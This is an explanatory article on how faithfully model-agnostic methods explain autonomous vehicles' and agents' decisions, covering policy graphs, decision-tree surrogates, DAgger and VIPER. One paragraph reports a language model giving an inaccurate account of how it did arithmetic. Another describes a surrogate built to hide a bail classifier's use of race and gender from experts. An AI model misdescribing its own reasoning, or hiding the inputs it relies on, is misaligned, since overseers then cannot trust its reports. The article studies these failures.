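# Model-agnostic explanation of autonomous decision models and the faithfulness of the explanations

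## What does it mean to explain an autonomous system's decision faithfully?

Autonomous systems such as underwater vehicles, driverless cars and software agents choose many of their own actions, and the people who run, build or investigate them often need to know why a system acted as it did. Model-agnostic methods explain these decisions without relying on what kind of program made them. They use recorded behaviour, queries to the system, or commentary from an expert who watches it. The resulting explanation can sound right but be wrong, and it is faithful to the extent that it reports what determined the decision.

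Suppose an underwater vehicle starts to spiral upwards in the middle of a mission. Its operator, in a control room on shore, sees a track on a chart. Only sound can carry a message any real distance under water, and it carries little data. The acoustic modems used in a Scottish sea loch in *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues, 2018) had a range of 3.5 kilometres and sent at most 13.9 kilobits per second. Nobody can steer a vehicle closely over such a link, so it acts unattended. The operator types a question asking why the vehicle is spiralling up.

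Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explain Yourself*, print a sample conversation with MIRIAM, a chat program based on an expert's spoken commentary on recorded missions. When the operator asks about a vehicle's upward spiral, MIRIAM offers two reasons that fit it, both with medium confidence. The vehicle may be surfacing to fix its position by GPS, or it may be moving to its safe depth of five metres. When the operator asks again later, MIRIAM gives only the GPS fix, now with high confidence. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* that an experienced operator could think of several explanations for such a change of behaviour, and a novice perhaps of none.

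The vehicle's decision model is the part of its software that selects its actions. It may consist of rules that engineers wrote, a planner that searches for a good sequence of actions, or a neural network. Its input is a description of the situation, called the state. For Gavriilidis and colleagues, the state covers battery, location, velocity, exclusion zones and objectives, and the possible behaviours include transit, survey, wait and GPS fix. The policy is the mapping from states to actions, which Sakai and Nagai (2021) write as π: s → a in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*. Two vehicles with quite different decision models can have the same policy.

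MIRIAM's answers are post hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces for an existing decision model. Such explanations can also come from training a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the decision model, and interpreting the surrogate instead.

### Behaviour, dependence and process

Suppose the operator learns that the vehicle is surfacing for a GPS fix because a survey is about to start and a good position will improve the survey data. That sentence can carry three separate claims:

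- A *behaviour claim* is about what the system does in which situations. Before a survey, this vehicle surfaces for a fix.
- A *dependence claim* is about which inputs the choice depends on. The coming survey made the difference, and without it the vehicle would have stayed down.
- A *process claim* is about what went on inside. The software computed that a fix would improve the data, and selected the ascent on that ground.

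Suppose that vehicles from three manufacturers all surfaced just before the survey in every logged mission. The first vehicle follows an engineer's rule to take a fix before a survey. The second has a planner that compares the predicted quality of the data with and without a fix. The third has a network that learned from old missions to react to the time since launch, because the survey began forty minutes into all of them.

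In the logs, the behaviour claim is true of all three vehicles. The dependence claim is false of the network, because that vehicle would still surface at forty minutes if the survey were postponed by an hour. The process claim is true only of the planner. The vehicle with the written rule does surface because a survey is coming, so the dependence claim is true of it, but its software contains no estimate of data quality, even though the engineer had data quality in mind.

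*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) discusses an experiment in which Hupkes and colleagues studied networks that evaluate nested sums such as 5−((2−3)+7). One strategy is to work out each bracket before using it, so the network should hold −1 after reading the 3. Another is to drop the brackets and flip the signs where needed, so the network should hold 6 at that point. Both strategies end at −1, so you can't tell from the output which one the network uses. Hupkes and colleagues had to examine the network's internal activity, which fitted the sign-flipping strategy better.

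In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59, and when asked how, its answer describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic found two parallel paths inside the model instead, one that approximates the sum and one that works out the last digit. The explanation is unfaithful because it misdescribes what the model did, even though the schoolbook method always gives the right sum.

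Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw the same distinction in terms of faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness requires the explanation and the model to produce the same outputs, while explanatory faithfulness also requires their steps to match. A proposed process that yields the wrong outputs cannot be the real one, but matching outputs do not prove that it is. Dependence claims fall between claims about outputs and claims about process. Anyone who can run the system can test them from outside by changing an input and watching the action, but the test needs situations that the logs may not contain.

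Researchers disagree about whether a process claim always has a single right answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, that computes the logical function XOR perfectly. With full access to the network, the researchers found many different sub-circuits that each reproduced the behaviour, and several valid interpretations of each sub-circuit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, however, argue that each model has a unique underlying explanation. This dispute concerns networks whose internals researchers can inspect. A method that never examines the internals is worse placed to make process claims, whichever side is right.

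### Four properties that come apart

Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, which much earlier work had conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still builds on this distinction and describes checking faithfulness as an open problem. Two other properties are fidelity, which is the measured agreement between a surrogate's outputs and the decision model's outputs on stated cases, and usefulness, which is whether the explanation helps somebody do a task better. An explanation can have any one of these four properties without the other three.

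An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations people have written and then supplies one for each decision of another model. Its training makes the text resemble a human explanation, but nothing guarantees that the text is connected to the decision. Such a generator might produce a fluent sentence about GPS whenever the vehicle rises. When the vehicle is actually rising to its safe depth, the sentence is just as convincing, but it is false and doesn't help the operator. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive explanation and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

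Fidelity alone does not make a surrogate an explanation. A table that lists every logged state beside the action that followed agrees perfectly with the decision model on those cases, but it contains no reason for any of the actions.

High fidelity does more harm when the surrogate is also plausible. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead, because correlated inputs let a surrogate reach the same outputs from different information. They built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, and a surrogate that left both out and used inputs such as earlier jail terms instead. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw the surrogate than when they saw the classifier's own rules. In the terms used above, the surrogate's behaviour claim was close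 to true, but its dependence claim was false about race and gender, the inputs that mattered.

Fidelity is also an average, so a surrogate with high fidelity can still explain some decisions falsely. In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2023), a surrogate matched the behaviour of marine vehicles in about 90% of simulated cases and 99% of 1,331 records from a trial on the Charles River in Boston. Yet one of the paper's four example explanations is false.

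An explanation can be faithful without being useful to the person who receives it. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) gives the example of a car's navigation system that routes the car off the motorway and back on at the next junction because a traffic message has reported an accident on the stretch between. The complete message log contains the true cause and would suit an engineer, but an ordinary driver couldn't understand or use it. The log also doesn't predict any other route, so its fidelity can't be measured.

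An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better at their task because highlighted punctuation alerts them to bad answers. But the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached any answer, and the highlighted punctuation, which helps users most, isn't even a plausible explanation.

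A faithful explanation also may not be useful. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested explanations that software derived from an agent's own tree of goals and plans, which ties them closely to the decision. Among 104 participants who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, those who got explanations trusted the systems no more than those who got none. In two of six situations, readers of the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly. Trust is a poor measure of usefulness, since a useful explanation can lower trust in a bad system, but the systems in this study had behaved well.

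Judging whether an explanation is faithful also requires settling what it claims. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the general requirement of faithfulness does not specify this, and that established tests disagree partly for that reason. In the vehicle example, suppose that a survey is coming and the battery is also low, either of which is enough to make the vehicle surface, and that the explanation names the survey. Two valid tests then give different results because they check different claims. If the survey is removed, the vehicle still surfaces, so the explanation fails as a claim about what the ascent depended on. If the survey is kept and the battery is restored, the vehicle also surfaces, so the explanation passes as a claim about what was sufficient.

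Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation of a complex model to be completely faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They propose judging faithfulness by degree, according to whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or in a particular region of the inputs. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model would not need an explanation. This argument is convincing for a large network, but less so for a vehicle that runs on forty written rules, because the author of the rules can check an explanation against the code.

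### "Why" and "why not"

A "why" question asks for the reasons behind something the system did, and a "why not" question asks for the reasons it did not do something else. In another sample conversation from Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, the operator notices that the vehicle has gone some time without a GPS fix and asks why it isn't taking one. The vehicle is not allowed to take fixes while in transit to the next point. The operator might not have discovered this constraint on the policy by watching the vehicle, even for a long time.

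People tend to ask for an explanation when a system departs from what they expected. *Explainable AI* (2017) gives the general form of the question as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q is what the person expected. In a study of automated planning, *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), 151 of the 168 questions users asked were of this kind and concerned specific decisions in the plan. Only 11 were about what some part of the planner was for or how it worked.

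An explanation can be shorter when the question names an alternative to what the system did. In Winikoff's example, an agent fetches its own staff card in order to get coffee from a kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that a colleague with a better coffee machine was out and that kitchen coffee is preferable to shop coffee. If the question is why the agent didn't borrow a colleague's card instead, only two parts remain: its own card was available, and it ranks its own card above someone else's. This answer leaves out four true reasons but is still faithful to the question. A short answer fails, however, if it assumes an alternative the person never considered. Winikoff suspects this happened with the pancake robot, whose answer explained why it didn't toss the pancake and so left out that the pancake was ready to turn.

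"Why" can also mean either *how come?* or *what for?*, a distinction Sakai and Nagai take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In their example, a person asks a robot for a cold drink and it heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. "Your younger brother drank it this morning" answers *how come?*, and "so that you can have a cold drink when you go out later" answers *what for?* Answers to *what for?* need care because the purpose may belong to the designer. The vehicle with the written rule surfaces to get better data only in the sense that its engineer wanted better data.

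### What different people need from an answer

*Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) found that only 67 of 135 papers on explaining autonomous vehicles specified whom the explanation was for. This omission matters because the audience determines which of the claims has to be true.

An operator has to decide during the mission whether to leave the vehicle alone. It helps a lot to be told correctly how the vehicle behaves, for example that it does this before a survey and will go back down afterwards. Gavriilidis and colleagues note that operators who lose trust in a vehicle may interrupt missions for no good reason. In an ordinary situation, a wrong account of the internal process may do no harm to the operator's decision.

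An engineer who has to change the behaviour needs more. Zednik assigns "how" questions to a system's creators, because knowing the states between input and output lets them intervene there. If the vehicle surfaces at the wrong moment, an engineer can correct the written rule by editing a line, but the network that reacts to the clock has to be retrained on missions with varied timetables. If the explanation attributes the surfacing to the coming survey in both cases, the engineer working on the network will look for the fault in the wrong place.

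Investigators want to know what happened on one particular occasion. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes a robot counterpart of the flight recorder that would store the robot's sequence of internal states just before an accident. A surrogate that is right 99% of the time is weak evidence here, since an accident may well fall in the remaining 1%. Less is required when a lender in the United States refuses credit. The official interpretation of the rules, which Shanklin and colleagues examine, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but it does not require the lender to describe how a factor counted against the applicant. A true claim about which factors the decision depended on is therefore enough.

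## How can an explanation method work without knowing what kind of model it explains?

An explanation method that does not depend on knowing the type of decision model needs another source of information about the system. This can be a log of states and actions, queries to the policy, a simulator, a program whose important function calls have been annotated, or a person who watches the system. Each source supports different claims. With any of them, the method also has to describe states in a vocabulary its audience understands, and if that vocabulary is poor, the explanation can be false even when the data are good.

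### Kinds of access

After an accident, an investigator may have only logs. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) build explanations from partial observations of an agent's actions and the states that followed, without using its program, internal state or training reward. They recorded 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps in their experiments. Such a record supports claims about how the agent behaves in the situations it contains.

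A log can support claims about what depends on what only with an added assumption. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, derive cause-and-effect graphs from replays of MicroRTS, a small strategy game, and assume that their variables include everything relevant. The variables are counts that experts nominated, such as the number of barracks the enemy has. They leave out where anything stands, although the game describes each of its 256 map squares by 27 features. Suppose a player who sees enemies close to the base builds more fighters, and the same enemies kill some workers. With no variable for distance, the graph could show the new fighters as a cause of the lost workers. Zhang and colleagues found that their models predict behaviour accurately, but accurate prediction doesn't rule out this kind of mistake.

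If the policy accepts queries, the method can run experiments by presenting chosen states and recording the actions that come back. For instance, moving the survey to a later time would expose the vehicle whose network reacts to the clock. *ORCAID* (2026) describes a current method of this type for policies with continuous actions. It records the policy at work, groups the visited states into clusters, adds random noise to the cluster centres to obtain new states, and fits rules to the policy's actions. The noise extends the data to situations the policy did not visit, but it can also produce states that never occur, such as a vehicle at the surface with the pressure reading of fifty metres. The policy's actions in those states may be irrelevant to any mission. Querying also assumes that the state contains everything the policy acts on. A network that stores information from the past hour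 may respond differently to the same state on two occasions.

Some methods need still more. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes *abstracted policy graphs*, which group similar states into a small graph of the agent's behaviour. Building one requires the policy, records of its interactions and a value function, which estimates the future reward expected from each state. A vehicle that runs on forty written rules has no value function, so somebody would have to construct one before using this method to explain the vehicle.

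A simulator shows what an alternative action would have led to. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, use one to explain a plan in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent jumps over a skull on its way to a key. Suppose the user asks why the agent doesn't walk left instead. The method simulates that alternative, finds that the move fails, and looks for a missing condition. The candidates are the concepts on the user's list that were absent at the point of failure, such as "no skull on the left". The method then samples nearby states and rules out any concept that is absent in a state where the move succeeds. It uses a remaining concept as the explanation, telling the user that the agent couldn't walk left because there was a skull on the left. If the user proposes attacking the skull instead, the method reports that an attack with a skull on the left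 costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20.

Sreedharan and colleagues designed the method to work for both programmed and trained agents, as long as it can sample experiences from the agent's model of the task. The method explains why the alternative is worse in that model. This explanation counts as the agent's reason only if we also assume, as Sreedharan and colleagues explicitly do, that the agent's decisions are sound for the model. An agent that had merely learned to jump at that spot would receive the same explanation, which would be true of the game but would not be why the agent jumped.

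A method that relies on a human observer needs no technical access to the system. The observer can explain a system even if its owner releases neither code nor logs. MIRIAM's answers about underwater vehicles came from an expert's commentary of this kind. This approach assumes that the observer's understanding of the task applies to the particular system. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people saw agents play the strategy game *StarCraft II* and then explained the agents in their own words. Two thirds of them had also seen explanations from software. Most of the 240 explanations that participants gave referred to a future action that the present one would make possible. One participant stated the point of the game, then wrote that "the AI thinks the next step is to attack". Nobody had shown the participant any thinking, so this is a process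 claim based on knowledge of the game.

### From function calls to sentences

Annotated function calls give an explanation method more information than an outside observer has, and the method doesn't need to interpret the robot's decision model, which roboticists call a controller. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) address the problem that even a colleague who can read a robot's code may learn little about how the robot behaves, particularly when statistical methods produced the policy. Their system uses a five-step process to write descriptions of the policy from its recorded behaviour.

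1. A programmer marks the functions that carry out actions and the variables that describe the robot's situation. Each time a marked function runs, the system logs the call and the values at that moment. The programmer needs access to the source code but doesn't have to understand how the controller chose the action. A call to the function that starts a GPS fix looks the same in the log whether a written rule or a neural network made it.

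2. The system turns the log into a graph. Each node is a state, and each link is an action that led from one state to another. Counting the links gives estimates of how often the robot takes action *a* in state *s*, written P(a | s), and of how often that action leads to state *s′*, written P(s′ | s, a). Later work calls this a policy graph.

3. People supply a list of predicates, which are yes/no tests on a state, each with a phrase for use in sentences. The underwater vehicle might have "the battery is low" and "the vehicle is in transit". A state that began as a long row of sensor values is now a short row of yeses and noes.

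4. To find out when the robot takes a certain action, the system collects the states in which it did so and writes each one as a combination of predicates. Joined by "or", the combinations form a description that is accurate but usually far too long to read. Boolean minimisation, a technique for simplifying logical formulas, then looks for a shorter formula that covers the same cases.

5. The system inserts the phrases for the remaining predicates into a sentence template.

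The fourth step does most of the work. Hayes and Shah illustrate it with an action that the robot takes under the condition

(C1 and not C2) or (not C1 and not C2).

"Not C2" appears in both halves, so the formula is equivalent to

(C1 or not C1) and not C2.

The first bracket is true in every state, which leaves "not C2". Suppose C1 means a low battery, C2 means the vehicle is in transit, and the action is a GPS fix. The log shows fixes outside transit with both low and good battery levels. The sentence becomes "I take a GPS fix when I am not in transit", which leaves out the battery because its level made no difference in the log.

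Minimisation is harder to trust when some combinations never occurred. Suppose the vehicle always had a low battery when it was out of transit. The log then doesn't show what it does out of transit with a good battery. If that unseen case may count either way, the shortest description is still "not in transit". If it counts as a case without a fix, the description becomes "low battery and not in transit". Both descriptions fit the log, but they predict different behaviour if the vehicle is out of transit with a good battery on the next mission.

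The same weakness affects the three vehicles that surfaced before every survey. If the list of predicates contains "a survey is about to start" but nothing about time, the method produces the same sentence about surveys for the written rule, the planner and the network that reacts to the clock. Adding "forty minutes have passed since launch" doesn't solve this, because both predicates were true at every ascent. Two descriptions of equal length then fit the log equally well, and minimisation gives no reason to prefer the true one.

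The system can also explain why the robot didn't do something. It takes the state in which the person expected the action and looks for similar states in which the robot did take it. It measures similarity by counting the predicates on which two states agree. It then describes both groups of states and reports where they differ. Suppose an operator asks why the vehicle didn't take a GPS fix when its state was "in transit, good battery", and the most similar recorded state in which it did take one was "not in transit, good battery". The system answers that the vehicle didn't take a fix because it was in transit, and that it takes one when it isn't.

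The word "because" in that answer is based on a comparison between two sets of recorded states, not on a test of whether taking the vehicle out of transit at that moment would lead to a fix. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, whose method descends from this one, hold that policy graphs can't yet answer such questions, because a counterfactual requires more than statistics about what happened. In their view, the closest substitute is to compare what each of the two actions would achieve. Even that fails if the agent seldom or never took the other action in that state, and people are especially likely to ask about actions that the agent never takes. Hayes and Shah's answer is best read as describing how this situation differs from those in which the action occurs. An operator can often use that information, provided that the difference is also what mattered to the policy.

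### What the choice of predicates decides

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give a small example of how a description of states can go wrong. An agent always goes up at a green traffic light and always goes left at a yellow one. At a red light it picks at random among left, down and right. It earns a reward for going up on green and a penalty for going up on red, so this policy is optimal. If the states are described only by the predicate "the light is red", green and yellow become the same state. Because yellow is ten times as common as green in the example, the graph shows the agent going left in about ten of eleven such cases. A user who asks about green lights will therefore be told that the agent usually goes left, when in fact it always goes up.

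The predicate "the light is green" would have avoided this error, but "red" scores better on action entropy, a common measure of quality. Action entropy measures how uncertain the next action remains once you know the state, and "red" separates the random behaviour at red lights from everything else. Green lights are too rare to affect the average much, even though the agent can only get a reward there.

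Similar failures occur with trained agents. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also studied *Overcooked*, a game in which two agents cook onion soup and deliver it. In one kitchen the agents stand in separate areas and have to pass ingredients over a counter. The researchers described one agent's states by what it was holding, the condition of the pots and the next move towards each item, and then had a copy of the agent act according to the resulting graph. The copy lost about 108 points, the original pair's entire average score. Adding what the partner was holding to the description made no difference. When the researchers added the direction in which the partner stood, the copy scored about as well as the original. An explanation based on either of the first two graphs could not have mentioned the partner's direction, although this agent's success depended on it.

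Each added predicate makes descriptions longer and harder to read. It also doubles the number of possible combinations, which spreads the same observations more thinly. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add that the critical states, which most need explaining, are often rare. Software can choose the divisions instead, but they may mean little to a person. A decision tree might split blood sugar into "high" and "low" at whatever threshold best separates the agent's actions. The conditions of the rules in *ORCAID* are inequalities over the state variables, and an engineer may be able to interpret a weighted sum of sensor readings that an operator can't.

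Sreedharan and colleagues build explanations from the users' own concepts. Users name the concepts they associate with the task, and a classifier learns to recognise each one from examples of states where it does or doesn't apply. If the search eliminates every candidate condition, no concept on the list can explain the failure, and the method reports that the vocabulary is incomplete. However, the search doesn't eliminate a concept that merely accompanies the real condition in all the sampled states, and the user receives that concept as the reason for the failure.

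### Three controllers and an expert's text

Hayes and Shah tested their system on three controllers built in quite different ways. The first was a tabular reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards and keeps its estimates in a table with an entry for each state and action. The second was a neural network that had also learned from rewards, and the third followed conditions that a programmer had written. The same procedure produced readable descriptions of all three. The annotation, the graph and the minimisation stay the same, and only the marked functions and the predicates have to fit the task.

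They establish much less about whether the descriptions are right. Hayes and Shah compared each generated description with an expert's summary of a successful strategy for the task. That comparison does not measure how often a description correctly gives the controller's action in new states. An expert who explains how to balance a pole, for example, describes what any good controller should do, but a particular network may balance it differently. If the network always drifted harmlessly to the left end of the track, a description that left out the drift would match the expert's summary better than a faithful one.

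Agreement with the expert is therefore evidence that the method can express a sensible strategy in sensible words, which mainly supports the plausibility of its descriptions. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* says the comparison showed that the descriptions made the robot more transparent, but that is a stronger claim than the comparison supports. The controller with written conditions allows a stricter test, because anyone can compare a description of its behaviour with its code. For the other two controllers, a simple check is to hold back some of the log and count how often the description gives the logged action.

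### Identical behaviour, different processes

Even perfect agreement with a model's decisions in every state would not show how the model reaches them. Suppose an engineer ran the planner of the vehicle that has one for every state it could encounter, stored the results in a table, and installed the table in a second vehicle. The two vehicles would act identically in every state, but the first would compare predicted outcomes before surfacing, while the second would only look up an entry.

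A method that uses only states and actions must give both vehicles the same explanation if their policies are equal, because its output depends only on the policy. "The vehicle surfaces before a survey" is true of both, but "The vehicle surfaced because it calculated that a fix would improve the data" is true only of the planner, so a method that gives the second explanation for both is wrong about the table. More data won't help, because the two vehicles would always generate the same data.

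A version of this argument appears in the philosophical debate about machine intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that two systems could be alike in all their actual and potential behaviour, yet only one be intelligent, because they processed information differently. His example is a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would but has no intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. That dispute is about what intelligence is, whereas the argument about explanation needs only the premise that different processes can produce the same behaviour, which the two vehicles show.

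Psychologists had already argued over how much the premise matters in practice in the 1970s, when they disagreed about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as abstract statements. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, showed that wide classes of representations can yield identical predictions about behaviour. A theory makes predictions only when it combines a representation with processes that work on it, so a change in the processes can compensate for a change in the representation. Anderson concluded that behavioural data could not settle whether images were pictorial without decisive physiological data, although parsimony and efficiency might narrow the choice. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, answered that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusions, and listed among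 Anderson's fallacies the claim that behavioural data cannot distinguish alternative models.

Hayes-Roth's objection partly holds for autonomous systems. Two programs seldom behave identically, and a more detailed log may distinguish them. If it includes response times, it will probably show that the planner takes longer on difficult states than on easy ones, while the table takes about the same time on all of them. A log can therefore provide evidence against a specific hypothesis about how the system decides. It can't rule out every alternative, because someone could build a table that waits as long as the planner would have taken.

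An agent trained to play *Sokoban* shows the limits of such evidence. In this puzzle, the agent pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent has no explicit model of the game with which to try out moves. Even so, agents of this design outperform some agents that do have one, and they improve when they get extra time to compute, much as a planner would. But Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that complex learned habits might produce the same behaviour, so they looked inside the network. They trained simple classifiers on its internal activity and could read off, for individual squares, the direction in which the agent would later push a box. When they altered that activity, the agent's actions changed as one would expect if the activity represented a plan. They concluded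 that the agent does plan, which is a well-supported process claim that they could not have reached with a model-agnostic method.

Statements about a system's goals run into a related difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat an agent as a reward function R, which represents what it wants, together with a planner p, which turns wants into a policy. They grant the observer perfect knowledge of the policy π and ask which pairs satisfy p(R) = π. For any reward function whatever, some planner does. Three simple pairs fit every policy:

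- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces π regardless of the reward.
- The reward is 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for all others, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for all others, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The same ascents fit a vehicle that wants good data and pursues it competently, one that wants nothing and follows a routine, and one that wants bad data and always does the opposite of what would get it. Most people would dismiss the last as absurd, based on assumptions about which goals and failings are reasonable. Those assumptions can't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't justify the dismissal either, because pairs like these three are among the simplest that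 fit. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but the same three pairs fit any policy of the kind it considers, including a robot's.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues deal with this by having the observer propose the goals. In *Overcooked*, the observer might suggest that the agent wants to deliver soup, and define this as using the serving counter while holding soup. The strength of the agent's intention in state *s* is the probability that it will eventually deliver soup. To calculate this, they take every path through the policy graph from *s* to a state where delivery is possible, multiply the path's probability by the probability that the agent delivers at the end of it, and add up the results. If the total passes a threshold such as 0.5, they attribute the intention to the agent. For one trained agent, this method attributed an intention in 77% of the time steps, and the agent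 fulfilled those intentions 91% of the time.

The same calculation also attributed intentions to an agent that chose every action at random, though in one kitchen it did so less than 0.1% of the time. The random agent appeared to fulfil these intentions reliably because, in a few states, random moves eventually complete the task. The number only forecasts behaviour, so evidence that an agent is trying to deliver soup has to come from outside the graph.

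## How does a simpler copy of a policy explain it?

A surrogate is itself a policy and gives an action for any state, whereas a policy graph summarises what an agent did. Engineers train the surrogate on examples of the original policy's actions, which is called policy distillation. The usual surrogate is a decision tree. *MAVIPER* (2022) describes a tree in which each internal node compares one feature of the state with a cutoff value and each leaf holds an action. To find the action for a state, you start at the top and follow the results of the tests down to a leaf. The tests along the way form the decision path, which serves as the explanation. The path shows why the surrogate chose the action, but the original policy may have chosen the same action for other reasons.

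### A tree worked by hand

Suppose the underwater vehicle can either surface or stay down, and an engineer has eight recorded states.

| State | Position error (m) | Battery (%) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 90 | stay down |
| B | 10 | 60 | stay down |
| C | 12 | 15 | surface |
| D | 18 | 70 | stay down |
| E | 20 | 40 | stay down |
| F | 30 | 80 | surface |
| G | 35 | 50 | surface |
| H | 40 | 30 | surface |

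The program that grows the tree tries every possible first test and keeps the one that best separates the actions. A cutoff of 25 metres on position error puts F, G and H on one side, where the vehicle always surfaced. On the other side, it stayed down in every state except C. If each side gets its majority action, the tree makes one mistake. Every cutoff on battery level makes at least two, so position error becomes the first test. Among the other five states, C has a battery level of 15% and the rest have at least 40%. A second test on battery level, with a cutoff at 27.5%, halfway between the two, removes the remaining mistake.

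The tree now gives the recorded action in all eight states. Its path for state C is "position error at most 25 metres, battery below 27.5%", which an operator could read as "the vehicle surfaced because its battery was low".

The cutoff of 27.5% is a guess, though. The vehicle's actual cutoff might be 20% or 35%, since the table fits both. The engineer would have to test the policy at a battery level of 30% to narrow the range.

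The order of the tests causes a deeper problem. For a new state with a position error of 40 metres and a battery level of 10%, the tree's path mentions only the position error, because the first test already leads to "surface". Another tree could test the battery first, and the position error only if the battery is adequate. The two trees give the same action in every state, but the second tree's path for this state mentions only the battery. Perfect agreement with the vehicle's policy therefore doesn't show which path gives the vehicle's reason.

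### Learning from the copy's own mistakes

A copy trained only on the original's states can do badly once it acts on its own, because one mistake can lead to more (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*). Suppose the copy chooses wrongly with probability ε in the states that the original visits, and a mission lasts T steps. If mistakes had no lasting effect, the copy would make about Tε of them. But a mistake can take the copy into a state unlike any in its training data, where it may go on making mistakes until the mission ends. The first mistake can come at any of T steps and can lead to mistakes on up to T steps, so the total can grow as T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, a copy that never recovers from its first mistake makes about 37 mistakes on average instead of one.

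Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Run the original policy, record its states and actions, and train a first copy on them.
2. Run the copy and record the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. Query the original for the action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add these states and actions to all the earlier data and train a new copy on the whole set.
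5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the copy that performs best on a validation test.

The copy thus learns what the original would do in the situations the copy itself gets into. Ross and colleagues proved that after enough rounds, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to T rather than T². This guarantee uses the error rate that the best available copy achieves on the states collected over all the rounds. DAgger also outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros*.

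Step 3 works only if the investigator can query the policy. An investigator who has only logs can train a first copy but can't correct it this way.

Accumulated error also matters less for an explanation than for a controller. When an operator asks about something the vehicle did, the state comes from the vehicle's own mission, and a tree trained on such missions has probably had similar examples. DAgger's extra data help with questions about unusual situations, but a small tree then has to use some of its tests on situations that only a bad copy would get into.

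### Concentrating on costly mistakes

DAgger treats all disagreements alike, although a wrong turn in open water may cost nothing and the same turn beside a reef may end the mission. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER to take account of this. VIPER uses the Q-function, where Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the original policy. V(s) is the total if it follows the original policy from the start. Each recorded state gets the weight

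V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where the minimum is over all the available actions. The weight is the loss from the worst possible action. If the vehicle expects 100 points in open water and would still get 99 after the worst turn, the weight is 1. Beside the reef, where the worst turn leaves nothing, it is 100. After each round of DAgger, VIPER draws a new training set from the collected data in proportion to these weights, so the tree has a hundred times as many copies of the reef state to learn from.

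VIPER produces much smaller trees than DAgger. In the Atari game *Pong*, a VIPER tree with 769 nodes won every point, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, a VIPER tree with a single test achieved a perfect score.

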